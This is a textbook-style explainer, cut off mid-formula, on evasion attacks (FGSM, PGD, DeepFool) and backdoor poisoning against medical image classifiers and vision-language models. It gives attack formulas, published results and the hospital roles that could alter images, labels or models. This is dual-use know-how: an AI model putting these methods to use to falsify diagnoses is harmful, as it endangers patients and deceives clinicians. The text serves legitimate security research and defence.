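# Backdoor attacks and evasion attacks on medical image classifiers

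## How medical image classifiers are trained and tested

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image, such as a chest X-ray, a photograph of a mole or a slide of stained tissue, and returns a probability for each diagnosis on a fixed list. Most are neural networks, which process the image through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. A computer adjusts the settings of these steps, called parameters, by working through labelled examples. Such classifiers and other AI tools for radiology are already on the market. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved 1,357 AI medical devices by 5 December 2025 (Lunde, 2026, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*), and 78% of such devices are for radiology, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*.

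An attacker can make a classifier misclassify an image in two ways. Suppose a patient has pneumonia, and a sound classifier gives the chest X-ray a pneumonia probability of 0.9. In an evasion attack, someone changes the brightness of the pixels by amounts too small for a radiologist to notice, and the probability drops to 0.1. The attack does not change the model, so the original file would still get 0.9, and an investigator who examined only the model would find nothing wrong. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the training data months earlier by adding X-rays that have a small white square in one corner (the trigger) and are all labelled "no pneumonia". The trained model classifies ordinary X-rays correctly, but when someone puts the same square on this patient's X-ray, the probability drops to 0.1.

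### The classifier and its two gradients

A classifier is a function f(x; θ), where x is the image as a list of pixel values and θ is the list of parameters, of which a modern network has millions. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes a well-known example, a 121-layer network for detecting pneumonia. The network takes a chest X-ray shrunk to 224 × 224 pixels and computes a single score z, which the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), converts into a probability of pneumonia.

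When there are more than two possible diagnoses, a classifier's design depends on whether they exclude each other. An eye with diabetic retinopathy has one grade of severity, from 0 to 4, so grading is a single-label task. The network gives a score zₖ to every grade k, and the softmax function, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A chest X-ray can show an enlarged heart and fluid around the lung at once, so reading it is a multi-label task. The network applies a separate sigmoid to each finding's score to decide whether that finding is present. Rajpurkar and colleagues also trained a version of CheXNet with 14 such outputs. An attacker who raises the probability of one diagnosis in a single-label classifier lowers the combined probability of the others, whereas a multi-label classifier can report a false finding alongside the true ones.

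Training requires a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on an example. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the network gives to the correct label y. A probability of 0.9 for the correct label gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. For multi-label tasks, developers add up the losses of the separate findings. Rajpurkar and colleagues weighted the loss of their pneumonia detector because few X-rays show the disease. With their weighting, if one image in a hundred has pneumonia, that image counts as much as the other ninety-nine together.

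A gradient lists how fast the loss changes when each number it depends on changes slightly. The loss depends on both the parameters θ and the pixels x, so it has a gradient for each. To train a classifier, developers compute the parameter gradient, ∂L/∂θ, on a small batch of images (16 at a time for CheXNet) and move the parameters a short step against it, θ ← θ − η ∂L/∂θ, where η is the step size. Repeating this many times lowers the loss on the training images. An attacker can raise the loss by leaving θ unchanged and moving the pixels a short step along the pixel gradient, ∂L/∂x. Evasion methods such as FGSM and DeepFool use pixel gradients. In *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024) define the attack as maximising the loss over a change δ to the image, with no pixel changing by more than a limit ε. Ordinary training minimises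 the same loss over θ.

A network with a single layer makes it plain what each kind of attacker needs. Let the pneumonia probability be p = sigmoid(θ·x), with one parameter per pixel, and let the image really show pneumonia. Then

∂L/∂θ = −(1 − p)x and ∂L/∂x = −(1 − p)θ.

The training step therefore adds a small multiple of the image to the parameters θ, so anyone who can supply training images can slightly change the model. An evasion attacker moves the pixels in the direction of −θ, so knowing θ helps greatly. The formulas are much more complicated in a deep network, but the parameters still depend on the training images, and the pixel gradient still depends on the parameters.

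### Data splits and scores

Developers fit the model's parameters on a training set, use a separate validation set to make choices such as when to stop training, and measure the final model's performance on a test set. For the pneumonia detector, Rajpurkar and colleagues used 98,637 images for training, 6,351 for validation and 420 for testing. They lowered the step size whenever the validation loss stopped improving and kept the model version with the lowest validation loss. No patient appeared in more than one set. Two X-rays of the same person look alike, so overlap would have inflated the test score.

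Regulators use the word "validation" differently. According to the regulatory-affairs outlet RAPS, the FDA uses it to mean confirming that a product consistently meets the requirements of its intended use, and in draft guidance it asks companies not to use the word for training and tuning. Such confirmation is uncommon in live clinical use. Lunde could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials.

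The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test images that the model gets right, but it is misleading when a disease is rare. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) released *ChestX-ray8*, a set of 108,948 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, of which 1,062 are labeled "pneumonia". A program that always answered "no pneumonia" would be 99% accurate on them.

Medical papers often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Turning a model's probability into a yes or no requires a threshold. For every possible threshold, the curve plots the share of diseased cases the model flags against the share of healthy cases it flags by mistake. The area under the curve equals the chance that a random image with the disease scores higher than a random image without it, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The version of CheXNet that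 predicts 14 labels reached 0.77 for pneumonia and 0.94 for emphysema. The AUROC doesn't show how well a model performs at the particular threshold a clinic picks. Like accuracy, it is an average over the images in the test set, so it depends on which images are included.

The labels behind these scores are less reliable than the scores' decimal places imply. Wang and colleagues used software to extract diagnoses from radiologists' written reports. When tested against human annotations of reports from another hospital network, the software had a precision of 0.90 (the share of its labels that were right) and a recall of 0.91 (the share of true findings that it caught). For pneumonia the precision was only 0.66, though that figure is based on just 40 positive reports. Radiologists also disagree with one another. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored each reader of the 420 test X-rays against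 the others, the four radiologists averaged 0.387 on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, and CheXNet got 0.435. Wrong labels are therefore common in chest X-ray datasets and are, by themselves, poor evidence of an attack.

### Fine-tuning

Labelled medical images are scarce. Galbusera and Cina (2024), in *Image annotation and curation in radiology*, call annotation a bottleneck because hospitals hold large archives of images that cannot be used to train a classifier until someone labels them. Makers of everyday photograph collections can pay online workers to label the images, but Wang and colleagues ruled this out for X-rays because the work takes medical training. Other causes of the scarcity, according to Dong and colleagues, are privacy concerns, the rarity of some conditions and the cost of acquiring images.

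Fine-tuning partly makes up for the shortage of medical data. The developer starts with parameters already trained on a large dataset and continues training them on the smaller medical one. CheXNet began as a network trained on ImageNet, a huge collection of everyday photographs, and further training on X-rays adjusted all of its layers. A variant that takes less computation freezes the layers that turn an image into a list of features and trains only the last layer.

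How well a classifier works with only a few medical images depends on the task. In *A Real-world Dataset and Benchmark For Foundation Model Adaptation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) extracted features with a frozen ImageNet network and classified new images by their similarity to examples from ten patients per class. The AUROC was 0.86 for detecting lesions in colon tissue but 0.55, barely above guessing, for 19 chest findings. Networks can also be pretrained on medical images, and *RadImageNet* collects radiology images from 131,872 patients for that purpose.

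Whichever starting point developers choose, they usually start with parameters they did not train. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) observe in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that most fine-tuning starts from a few standard public models. An attacker can download the same models and prepare poisoned images that target them in advance.

### Who handles the images and the model

An image passes through several systems on its way to a diagnosis. In *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting*, Chatterjee, Duda and colleagues (2024) describe this route in their own hospital network. CT scanners send images to the hospital's picture archive (PACS), which forwards suitable scans to a cloud server. The server runs the AI software and returns the results to the archive and to the radiologist's reporting program. Over 60 days, it processed 991 scans with an average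 turnaround of 2.8 minutes. The software measured liver fat, but an X-ray classifier could run on the same server.

The hospital network connected its systems to the cloud through a private link, which helps keep outsiders out but offers much less protection against someone with legitimate access to the scanner, archive or server. Radiologists could check the software's outline of the liver before putting its measurements into a report, but they would have less to check if the software gave only a probability.

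The attacker's point of access also affects which alterations will work. The X-rays in ChestX-ray8 were originally about 3000 × 2000 pixels. Wang, Peng and colleagues reduced them to 1024 × 1024, and the CheXNet developers reduced them again to 224 × 224. Changes made at the scanner have to survive this shrinking, but an attacker on the server can alter the image after it has been resized.

For their 2023 training dataset of 22,349 images, Wang and colleagues fetched images from hospital systems and removed patients' identities before the files left the hospital. Each image then got a first label from a medical trainee, a blood test or an existing model. A specialist with more than ten years' experience verified each label, so a false one would have remained only if the specialist missed it. Software assigned the labels in ChestX-ray8, and no doctor reviewed them one by one.

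Many people thus have a chance to interfere, though with different things:

| Who | What they could change | When they could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff with access to the scanner or archive | The pixels of a patient's image | At use |
| Operator of the AI server | The image just before classification, or the model file | At use |
| Hospital that contributes training data | Training images, and the reports that supply labels | Before training |
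| Annotator | Labels, but usually not pixels | Before training |
| Publisher of a dataset | Training images and labels | Before training |
| Publisher of a pretrained model | The starting parameters | Before fine-tuning |
| Company that trains the model for a hospital | Data, code and parameters | During training |

### Threat models and the NIST taxonomy

Security researchers state their assumptions about an attacker in a threat model, which covers what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), a study of backdoor detection in a small chest X-ray classifier, has an unusually complete one. The attacker may put a trigger on a limited share of the training images (the experiments use 1%, 5% and 10%) and relabel them with one target class, the diagnosis the attacker wants. The attacker cannot change the network's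 design, its loss or the training procedure. The defender has the finished model and the whole training set, but does not know the trigger, the target class or the share of poisoned images.

*BAPLe++* (2026) studies prompt learning, in which a developer leaves a large pretrained model frozen and trains only a small add-on, the prompt, to adapt it to a new task. In one scenario, a hospital sends clean, correctly labelled images to a service provider, which returns a prompt with a backdoor in it. Inspecting the hospital's images would not reveal the backdoor, so a defence that searches the training set, though sensible under the other threat model, would be useless here.

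The standard reference for general vocabulary is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, currently in its 2025 edition by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute the pixel gradient directly; NIST's definition extends to full knowledge of the system, including the training data. A black-box attacker can at most submit images and see the model's outputs, and has to estimate the gradient or compute one on a substitute model. NIST calls everything in between "gray-box", such as an attacker who knows the network's design but not its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical and white-box attacks mainly useful for testing a system against the worst case.

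An evasion attack is targeted if the attacker chooses the wrong diagnosis, and non-targeted if any wrong diagnosis will do. With only two classes, such as pneumonia and no pneumonia, the two kinds of attack are the same because only one wrong diagnosis is possible. Writers on data poisoning often use "targeted" differently. Goldblum and colleagues call an attack targeted if it is aimed at particular inputs or individuals, such as one person's voice, and untargeted if it degrades the model on a wide range of inputs.

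The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen. Poisoning attacks happen during training, when an attacker may control some of the data, labels, parameters or code. Evasion attacks happen during deployment, when the attacker can alter only the model's inputs. Backdoor attacks are classed as poisoning, but they also involve the deployment stage, because someone has to add the trigger to the patient's image later. Vassilev and colleagues describe them as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. They also mention that attackers can introduce backdoors through the source code, mainly when the model's owner has outsourced the training.

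## Evasion attacks: altering the image given to a finished model

An evasion attacker takes an image x that the classifier gets right and adds a change r, which has one number per pixel. The altered image, x + r, is an adversarial example if r is small and changes the classifier's diagnosis. A norm measures the overall size of r. Most medical studies use the maximum norm, ‖r‖∞, which is the largest change to any single pixel, and set a limit ε on it. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the file stores 256 grey levels, ε = 1/255 allows the attacker to change every pixel by one grey level. The Euclidean norm, ‖r‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A limit on this norm allows a large change to a few pixels if the others hardly change.

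Neither norm measures whether a radiologist would notice the change or whether the image still shows the same disease. If someone forges a scan by painting in a convincing tumour, a classifier that reports a tumour has classified the image correctly. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) distinguish such forgeries from adversarial examples, which leave the medical content unchanged. They consider adversarial examples the more likely attack because a realistic forgery is hard to produce, while noise below a small limit is certain to leave the image looking real.

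### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The attacker fixes the limit ε and tries to raise the loss as far as possible within it. Let g = ∇ₓL be the pixel gradient. For a small change r,

L(x + r) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ gᵢrᵢ.

Each pixel contributes its own term to the sum, so the attacker can choose the best change for each pixel separately. Where gᵢ is positive, the best allowed change is +ε, and where gᵢ is negative, it is −ε. This gives

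x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL),

and the loss rises by about ε Σᵢ|gᵢ|. A pixel with very little influence moves as far as the most influential one, because under the maximum norm the extra movement costs nothing. To obtain one particular wrong diagnosis, the attacker computes the loss for that diagnosis and steps the opposite way, which lowers it.

A linear classifier shows how much such a step can do. Take an X-ray of 480 × 480 pixels, 230,400 in all, and a classifier that computes the score f(x) = w·x + b and reports pneumonia when the score is positive. Suppose every weight in w is either +0.001 or −0.001, and a patient with pneumonia gets a score of 0.5, which the sigmoid function turns into a probability of 0.62. FGSM darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens the others. With ε = 1/255, each pixel lowers the score by 0.001/255, or about 0.000004. All 230,400 pixels together lower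 it by 0.90, to −0.40. The probability of pneumonia falls to 0.40 and the diagnosis flips, although no pixel has moved by more than one grey level. (The sum assumes that no pixel was already fully black or white.)

For an image with n pixels and an average weight of size m, the score moves by εmn. How visible the change is depends on ε, but its effect also grows with the number of pixels. With the same weights, an image of 48 × 48 pixels would allow a shift of only 0.009. The shift also depends on the sign of each pixel's change. If the attacker moved each pixel up or down by one grey level at random, most of the contributions would cancel, and the score would typically shift by about 0.002, or 1/480 of the shift under FGSM. Bortsova and colleagues made a similar comparison on real classifiers. Their attacks lowered the AUROC of networks that detect cancer in tissue images from 0.87 to 0.56.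 When they shuffled the same pixel changes into random positions, the AUROC stayed at 0.87.

In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so a single long step can go astray. On some datasets FGSM never fools the network on every image, however large ε is. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the usual test of robustness, takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

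xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(xₜ))).

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to the limit. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the limits. On the linear classifier above, PGD with enough steps ends at the same image as FGSM, because the signs of the gradient never change. On a deep network, PGD is usually much stronger than FGSM. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the runs ended at many different altered images with nearly equal losses. They conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would do much better. Their evidence came from small pictures of digits and everyday objects, but *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack. Medical studies also often use the Carlini–Wagner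 attack, which replaces the loss with the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score of any other class.

### DeepFool

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the smallest change r, measured in the Euclidean norm, that alters the diagnosis, rather than fixing the size of the change and maximising the loss.

For a linear classifier the answer is exact. The images with f(x) = 0 form a flat boundary between the two diagnoses, and the shortest path to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, which here means along w. Substituting r = cw into f(x + r) = 0 gives f(x) + c‖w‖² = 0, and therefore

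r = −f(x)w/‖w‖².

In the X-ray example, ‖w‖² = 230,400 × 0.001² = 0.2304, so r = −2.17w and each pixel value changes by about 0.0022. FGSM changed each value by 0.0039, nearly twice as much as necessary. The two methods change the image in the same direction here only because all the weights have the same size. With unequal weights, DeepFool changes pixels with larger weights more than the rest. A change of 0.0022 is a little over half a grey level. Ordinary image files cannot store fractions of a level, so in practice the attacker would change about 55% of the pixels by one full level.

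The boundary of a deep network is curved. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, takes the step above with the gradient ∇f(x) in place of w, and repeats from the new image until the diagnosis changes. It then enlarges the total change by 2% to carry the image across the boundary. With more than two classes, each step moves toward the nearest boundary, so the attacker cannot choose which wrong diagnosis results. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fewer than three steps usually sufficed, though the resulting change is not guaranteed to be the smallest possible. For GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, the average DeepFool change was 0.19% of the image's own Euclidean norm, while FGSM needed 4.7% to fool the network on 90% of images.

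DeepFool stops altering an image just past the decision boundary, where the classifier is almost undecided, so a slight later change to the file may restore the original diagnosis. PGD continues until it has used all its steps, and tends to produce errors that the classifier makes with high confidence. PGD therefore better suits an attacker who needs a dependable result. DeepFool is better for measuring how much an image must change before the classifier gets it wrong, which is what its inventors proposed it for.

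Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave much like the linear classifier above. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this idea on networks made of linear pieces, each covering a region of possible images. An image and its FGSM version lay in different regions, and the network was less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. Many small changes still add up to a large one, but real networks are not linear over the distance an attack covers.

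### The first tests on medical classifiers

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues built three classifiers by fine-tuning ResNet-50, a 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet. They built one each to detect diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina, pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. They attacked the classifiers with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.02. For the black-box version, they trained a second network of the same design, used it to compute the changes, and gave the altered images to the first.

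They also tried adversarial patches, visible patterns that work on any image because the attacker optimises them over the whole training set. As a control, they pasted patches made from the real image that the classifier had most confidently assigned to the target class. The table gives the accuracy of each classifier.

| Images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
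| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

All three tasks have two classes, so random guessing would score about 50%. An accuracy of zero means the attacker decided the answer on every image. The classifiers gave those wrong answers with an average confidence of 100%.

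Finlayson and colleagues expected the motive to be fraud. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, an insurer pays for skin surgery only if a classifier confirms the diagnosis, and a dishonest dermatologist adds noise to photographs of harmless moles. Submitting a photograph of another patient's melanoma would be simpler, but skin photographs, X-rays and retinal images are often distinctive enough to identify a patient, so the insurer could detect the swap by comparing the photograph with the patient's earlier images. An adversarial example would pass that check because it is still the patient's own image. The dermatologist could also keep to borderline cases, where experts disagree and a human reviewer would struggle to prove fraud.

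Li and Liu (2023), in *The Threat of Adversarial Attack*, repeated the basic result on a smaller scale. They used FGSM to attack a classifier of COVID-19 CT images and cut its accuracy on non-COVID scans from 80% to 0%. However, their test set had only about 40 such scans, and the alteration was visible at their largest setting.

### Why medical classifiers seemed easier to fool

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, used the same three tasks, again with ResNet-50, and looked for the smallest ε at which the attacks would succeed. At ε = 1/255, white-box PGD reduced accuracy to 0% on the retinal images and X-rays and 0.4% on the skin photographs. FGSM reduced it to 1% on the retinal images, 2% on the X-rays and 30% on the skin photographs. At 0.3/255, PGD still reduced accuracy on the X-rays from 94% to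 0.6%. A change that small is less than one grey level, and saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase it. An attacker would therefore have to make the change inside the AI server, after the software had loaded the file. FGSM at 0.3/255 was more effective when there were more possible chest diagnoses, leaving an accuracy of 16% with two, 10% with three and 3% with four.

Ma and colleagues concluded that medical images are much easier to attack than everyday photographs, which they said typically require a perturbation of more than 8/255. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the figure for photographs comes from targeted attacks, which have to produce one chosen class among many, while Ma and colleagues counted any wrong diagnosis as a success.

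They offered two explanations. The first is that medical images are full of fine biological texture, and in some of them the pixel gradient is large over wide areas, including areas unrelated to the disease. They gave more weight to the second, that a network designed to tell apart a thousand kinds of object is too complex for a two-way medical decision. When they plotted the loss around individual images, it rose steeply around the medical images and stayed nearly flat around the photographs.

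Newer work suggests that using a smaller network does not solve the problem on its own. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) compared four compact models on medical image sets, and all four performed much worse under both FGSM and PGD. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) points instead to nonrobust features in the data, which are patterns that help predict the diagnosis but that a tiny change to the pixels can reverse. Training only for accuracy rewards a classifier for using these patterns, whatever its size.

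Ma and colleagues also found that the attacks they tested were easy to detect. They trained simple detectors on the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer, and these separated altered from clean images with an AUROC above 0.98 for every attack and every task. A detector trained only on FGSM images perfectly recognised images altered by the other three attacks. On everyday photographs, comparable detectors often scored below 0.80 against some attacks. The researchers explained the difference using maps of the image regions that most influenced each prediction. In a photograph of a cat, the attack moved the influential region from the ear to the face, which is still part of the cat. In medical images, the region moved from the lesion to tissue irrelevant to the diagnosis, and this shift left an unusual pattern inside the network.

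However, none of these attacks was designed to avoid a detector. Ma and colleagues suggested that an attack concentrated on the diseased region might be harder to detect. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a detection method that disturbs each image slightly and compares the predictions, and reports very high detection rates for white-box attacks on radiology models.

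### When the attacker does not have the model

In the black-box test by Finlayson and colleagues, the attacker's substitute network had the same design and ImageNet pretraining as the target. Bortsova and colleagues investigated how much an attack depends on such similarities. Their attacker could not submit images to the target model, so had to compute FGSM or PGD on a surrogate, a model the attacker trains as a stand-in. They used two network designs, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, to detect diabetic retinopathy, chest X-ray findings and the spread of breast cancer to lymph nodes. They set ε at 1% of the full brightness range because larger changes were noticeable to the lead authors. No panel of radiologists assessed whether the changes were visible.

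The table shows the target's AUROC, averaged over both attacks and both designs. An AUROC of 0 means the attacked model ranked every diseased case below every healthy one.

| Target and surrogate | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pretrained target, no attack** | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Surrogate also pretrained, same design | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Surrogate also pretrained, different design | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
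| Surrogate not pretrained, same design | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| **Target not pretrained, no attack** | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Surrogate not pretrained, same design and data | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same design, data from other patients | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Different design, data from other patients | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

On retinal images, the attack lowered the AUROC only from 0.94 to 0.80 when the attacker's surrogate lacked the target's pretraining, but completely reversed the target's ranking of the images when the surrogate shared it. Pretraining helped the attacker most on the tasks where it most improved the classifier. On lymph-node images it did not improve accuracy, and the attack worked better between networks that had not been pretrained. The researchers think shared pretraining helps the attacker because networks with the same starting parameters keep some of the same features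 and so draw similar boundaries between diagnoses.

The attack was also weaker when the surrogate and target models were trained on different data, even if the two sets were the same size and came from the same hospital collection. For retinal networks without pretraining, when the surrogate's data was also halved, the target still scored 0.75 under attack, not far below its normal 0.86.

When data are scarce, though, giving up pretraining to gain protection makes a classifier much worse at its task. Bortsova and colleagues trained some retinal classifiers on a tenth of their usual data. The attack hardly affected those without pretraining, whose AUROC fell from 0.61 to 0.60, but a classifier that weak is of little use to a clinic. Those with pretraining had an AUROC of 0.88, which fell to 0.13 when the attack used a pretrained surrogate of the same design, trained on other patients.

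Bortsova and colleagues dispute the conclusion that medical systems are easy to attack. In their setting, the alterations became visible before they were highly effective. The two findings are compatible because Ma and colleagues studied an attacker who has the model. For an attacker without the model, success depends on how much of the target can be copied. An attacker can copy nearly everything when a hospital fine-tunes a standard public network on a public dataset, but lacks an important part if the training data are private.

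### Results on newer models

Classifiers trained in the ordinary way still fail when the attacker has the model. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* reports tests of AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, on five biomedical image datasets at ε = 4/255. The balanced accuracy of ordinarily trained models, which is the average of their per-class accuracies, fell to 0%. Models trained with adversarial examples added to the training data, a method called adversarial training, kept between 57% and 74%.

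Some medical models are only partly vulnerable to evasion attacks. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) examined a network that takes the place of a human reader when hospitals adjust CT scanner settings. The strongest white-box attack succeeded close to half the time, both in changing whether the network detected a lesion and in changing where it located one.

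Some recent attacks drop the limit ε on how much each pixel can change. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to alter an X-ray in ways that look like ordinary differences between radiographs, and compares the results with FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner on several classifiers. Such an image may differ from the original by far more than ε at many pixels and still look genuine, so a classifier that withstands every change below ε may still misclassify it.

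Vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image, are also vulnerable. In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) used open models from the Qwen family and 88,995 pairs of medical images and questions, covering eight kinds of image from CT to microscopy. Models fine-tuned in the standard way answered 95% of the questions correctly on clean images and about 25% under PGD. The attack is the same as for a classifier, except that the loss measures how unlikely the model is to produce the correct written answer.

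Pramana and colleagues needed the models' gradients, which companies do not release for their commercial systems. Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, attacked six vision-language models without gradients, including two closed models from 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their method locates the medically important region and leaves it unchanged. It alters ten patches of background so that four public surrogate image-recognition models associate the image with a false diagnosis and shift their attention away from the lesion. The test set had 1,000 images, and ε was 16/255, much larger than in the classifier studies.

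A language model graded the answers from 0 to 1 on how well they conveyed a wrong but plausible diagnosis. The attack scored 0.79 on the open model InternVL and 0.75 on Qwen, but 0.46 to 0.48 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. With ε reduced to 4/255, the scores dropped to 0.43 on Qwen and 0.33 on Gemini. A score of 0.48 is a grade and does not mean that 48% of the attacks succeeded. As Bortsova and colleagues found with classifiers, the attack still works on a model the attacker cannot inspect, but it works less well and needs larger changes.

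### What each attack requires

FGSM, PGD and DeepFool compute a change for one image, so the attacker must obtain that image in digital form and replace it before it reaches the classifier. Poisoning the training data would not help, and a stolen copy of the model is not enough without access to the patient's file. The attacker must also reproduce the cropping, resizing and rescaling done before classification, because otherwise the gradient is computed for a different input from the one the model receives.

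The attacker also needs a source of gradients. *Testing the limits* (Zarras, 2025) describes three alternatives for attackers who lack the model's parameters. A transfer attacker relies on a surrogate model and never contacts the target. If the target returns probabilities, a score-based attacker can estimate the gradient by submitting slightly different versions of an image and comparing the results. Testing the pixels of the 480 × 480 X-ray one at a time would take 230,400 submissions, so practical methods change many pixels at once. If the target returns only a diagnosis, a decision-based attacker starts with a heavily altered image that the target already misdiagnoses, then gradually reduces the alteration, checking each time that the diagnosis is still wrong.

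Evasion attacks take little computation when the attacker has gradients. FGSM needs one gradient per image, and the version of PGD that Finlayson and colleagues used needs 20. DeepFool takes only a few steps, but each step computes a gradient for every class it considers. On 2015 hardware, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured 50 to 80 milliseconds per image for FGSM and 510 to 800 for DeepFool on networks trained on ImageNet. Even at 800 milliseconds, a thousand images would take about 13 minutes. The attack by Ghosh and colleagues needs more computation because it takes 300 steps per image on four surrogates.

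Access is harder for an attacker to obtain than computing time. In the hospital network described earlier, the archive forwarded scans to the AI server automatically. To alter them on the way, an attacker would need software somewhere on that route to intercept every image whose diagnosis they wanted to change. A universal perturbation, a single alteration that works on most images, removes the need to compute a new change each time, but the attacker still has to add it to each image.

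## Backdoor attacks: altering what the model learns

A backdoor attacker chooses a pattern and then gets the model to learn it. A universal perturbation instead exploits a weakness that the trained model already has, so the attacker has to search for a pattern that works. The backdoor attacker therefore needs no gradients when the patient's image arrives, but has to interfere before the hospital starts using the classifier.

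### Two conditions on one model

Let f be the finished classifier, x a clean image with the correct diagnosis y, and t the target class. Let B be the function that inserts the trigger into an image. The model has a backdoor if

f(x) = y and f(B(x)) = t.

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) defines the attack by this pair of equations, which must both hold for the same parameters. In practice neither holds on every image, so clean accuracy measures the share of clean images the model classifies correctly, and the attack success rate measures the share of triggered images it assigns to the target class. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) computes the attack success rate over all test images, including those that already belong to the target class. If 70% of the test X-rays are healthy and the target class is "healthy", a perfect model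 that ignores the trigger would still score 70%. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by leaving out images of the target class.

The target may also depend on the true diagnosis. An attacker might want the trigger to make the classifier label melanoma as a harmless mole without changing any other diagnosis. *Explainability Matters* (Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues, 2021) attacked a multi-label chest X-ray classifier by setting the target finding's label to 1 and all other labels to 0 on every poisoned image. This teaches the model to add a false finding and drop the true ones when the trigger is present.

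The two equations need two further requirements. First, the trigger must not change the correct diagnosis, which rules out forgeries such as a painted-in tumour. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) includes this requirement in its definition. Second, an honestly trained model must ignore the trigger. Without this requirement, the classifiers that Finlayson and colleagues fooled with adversarial patches would count as backdoored, although nobody had tampered with them. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) compares the backdoored model with a normal one that gives the same correct answer with and without the trigger.

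### The mask formula and the training loss

The usual way to insert a trigger is

B(x) = x(1 − m) + k·m,

where k is an image of the trigger, m is a mask, and the multiplication works pixel by pixel. Nwadike and colleagues use a mask that is 1 where the trigger sits and 0 everywhere else, so the trigger replaces those pixels and the rest of the X-ray stays as it was. A 10 × 10 square covers 0.2% of a 224 × 224 image. It may turn a black pixel white, which is the largest change possible under the maximum norm.

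When m is between 0 and 1, the formula blends the trigger into the image. *FIBA* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2021), a study of backdoors in medical imaging, gives this version. For example, if a pixel has the value 0.30 and the trigger is white (1.00) at that point, m = 0.2 gives 0.44. *PASTA* (2026), which attacks a newer type of network called the vision transformer, still describes a trigger pattern with a scaling parameter as the common method. Triggers that warp the image slightly or alter its frequency content need a different B.

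To plant the backdoor, the attacker applies B to some training images, labels them t and puts them in the dataset. If C is the set of clean training images, P the set of poisoned ones and N the total, the developer minimises

L(θ) = (1/N) [ Σ_C ℓ(f(x; θ), y) + Σ_P ℓ(f(B(x); θ), t) ],

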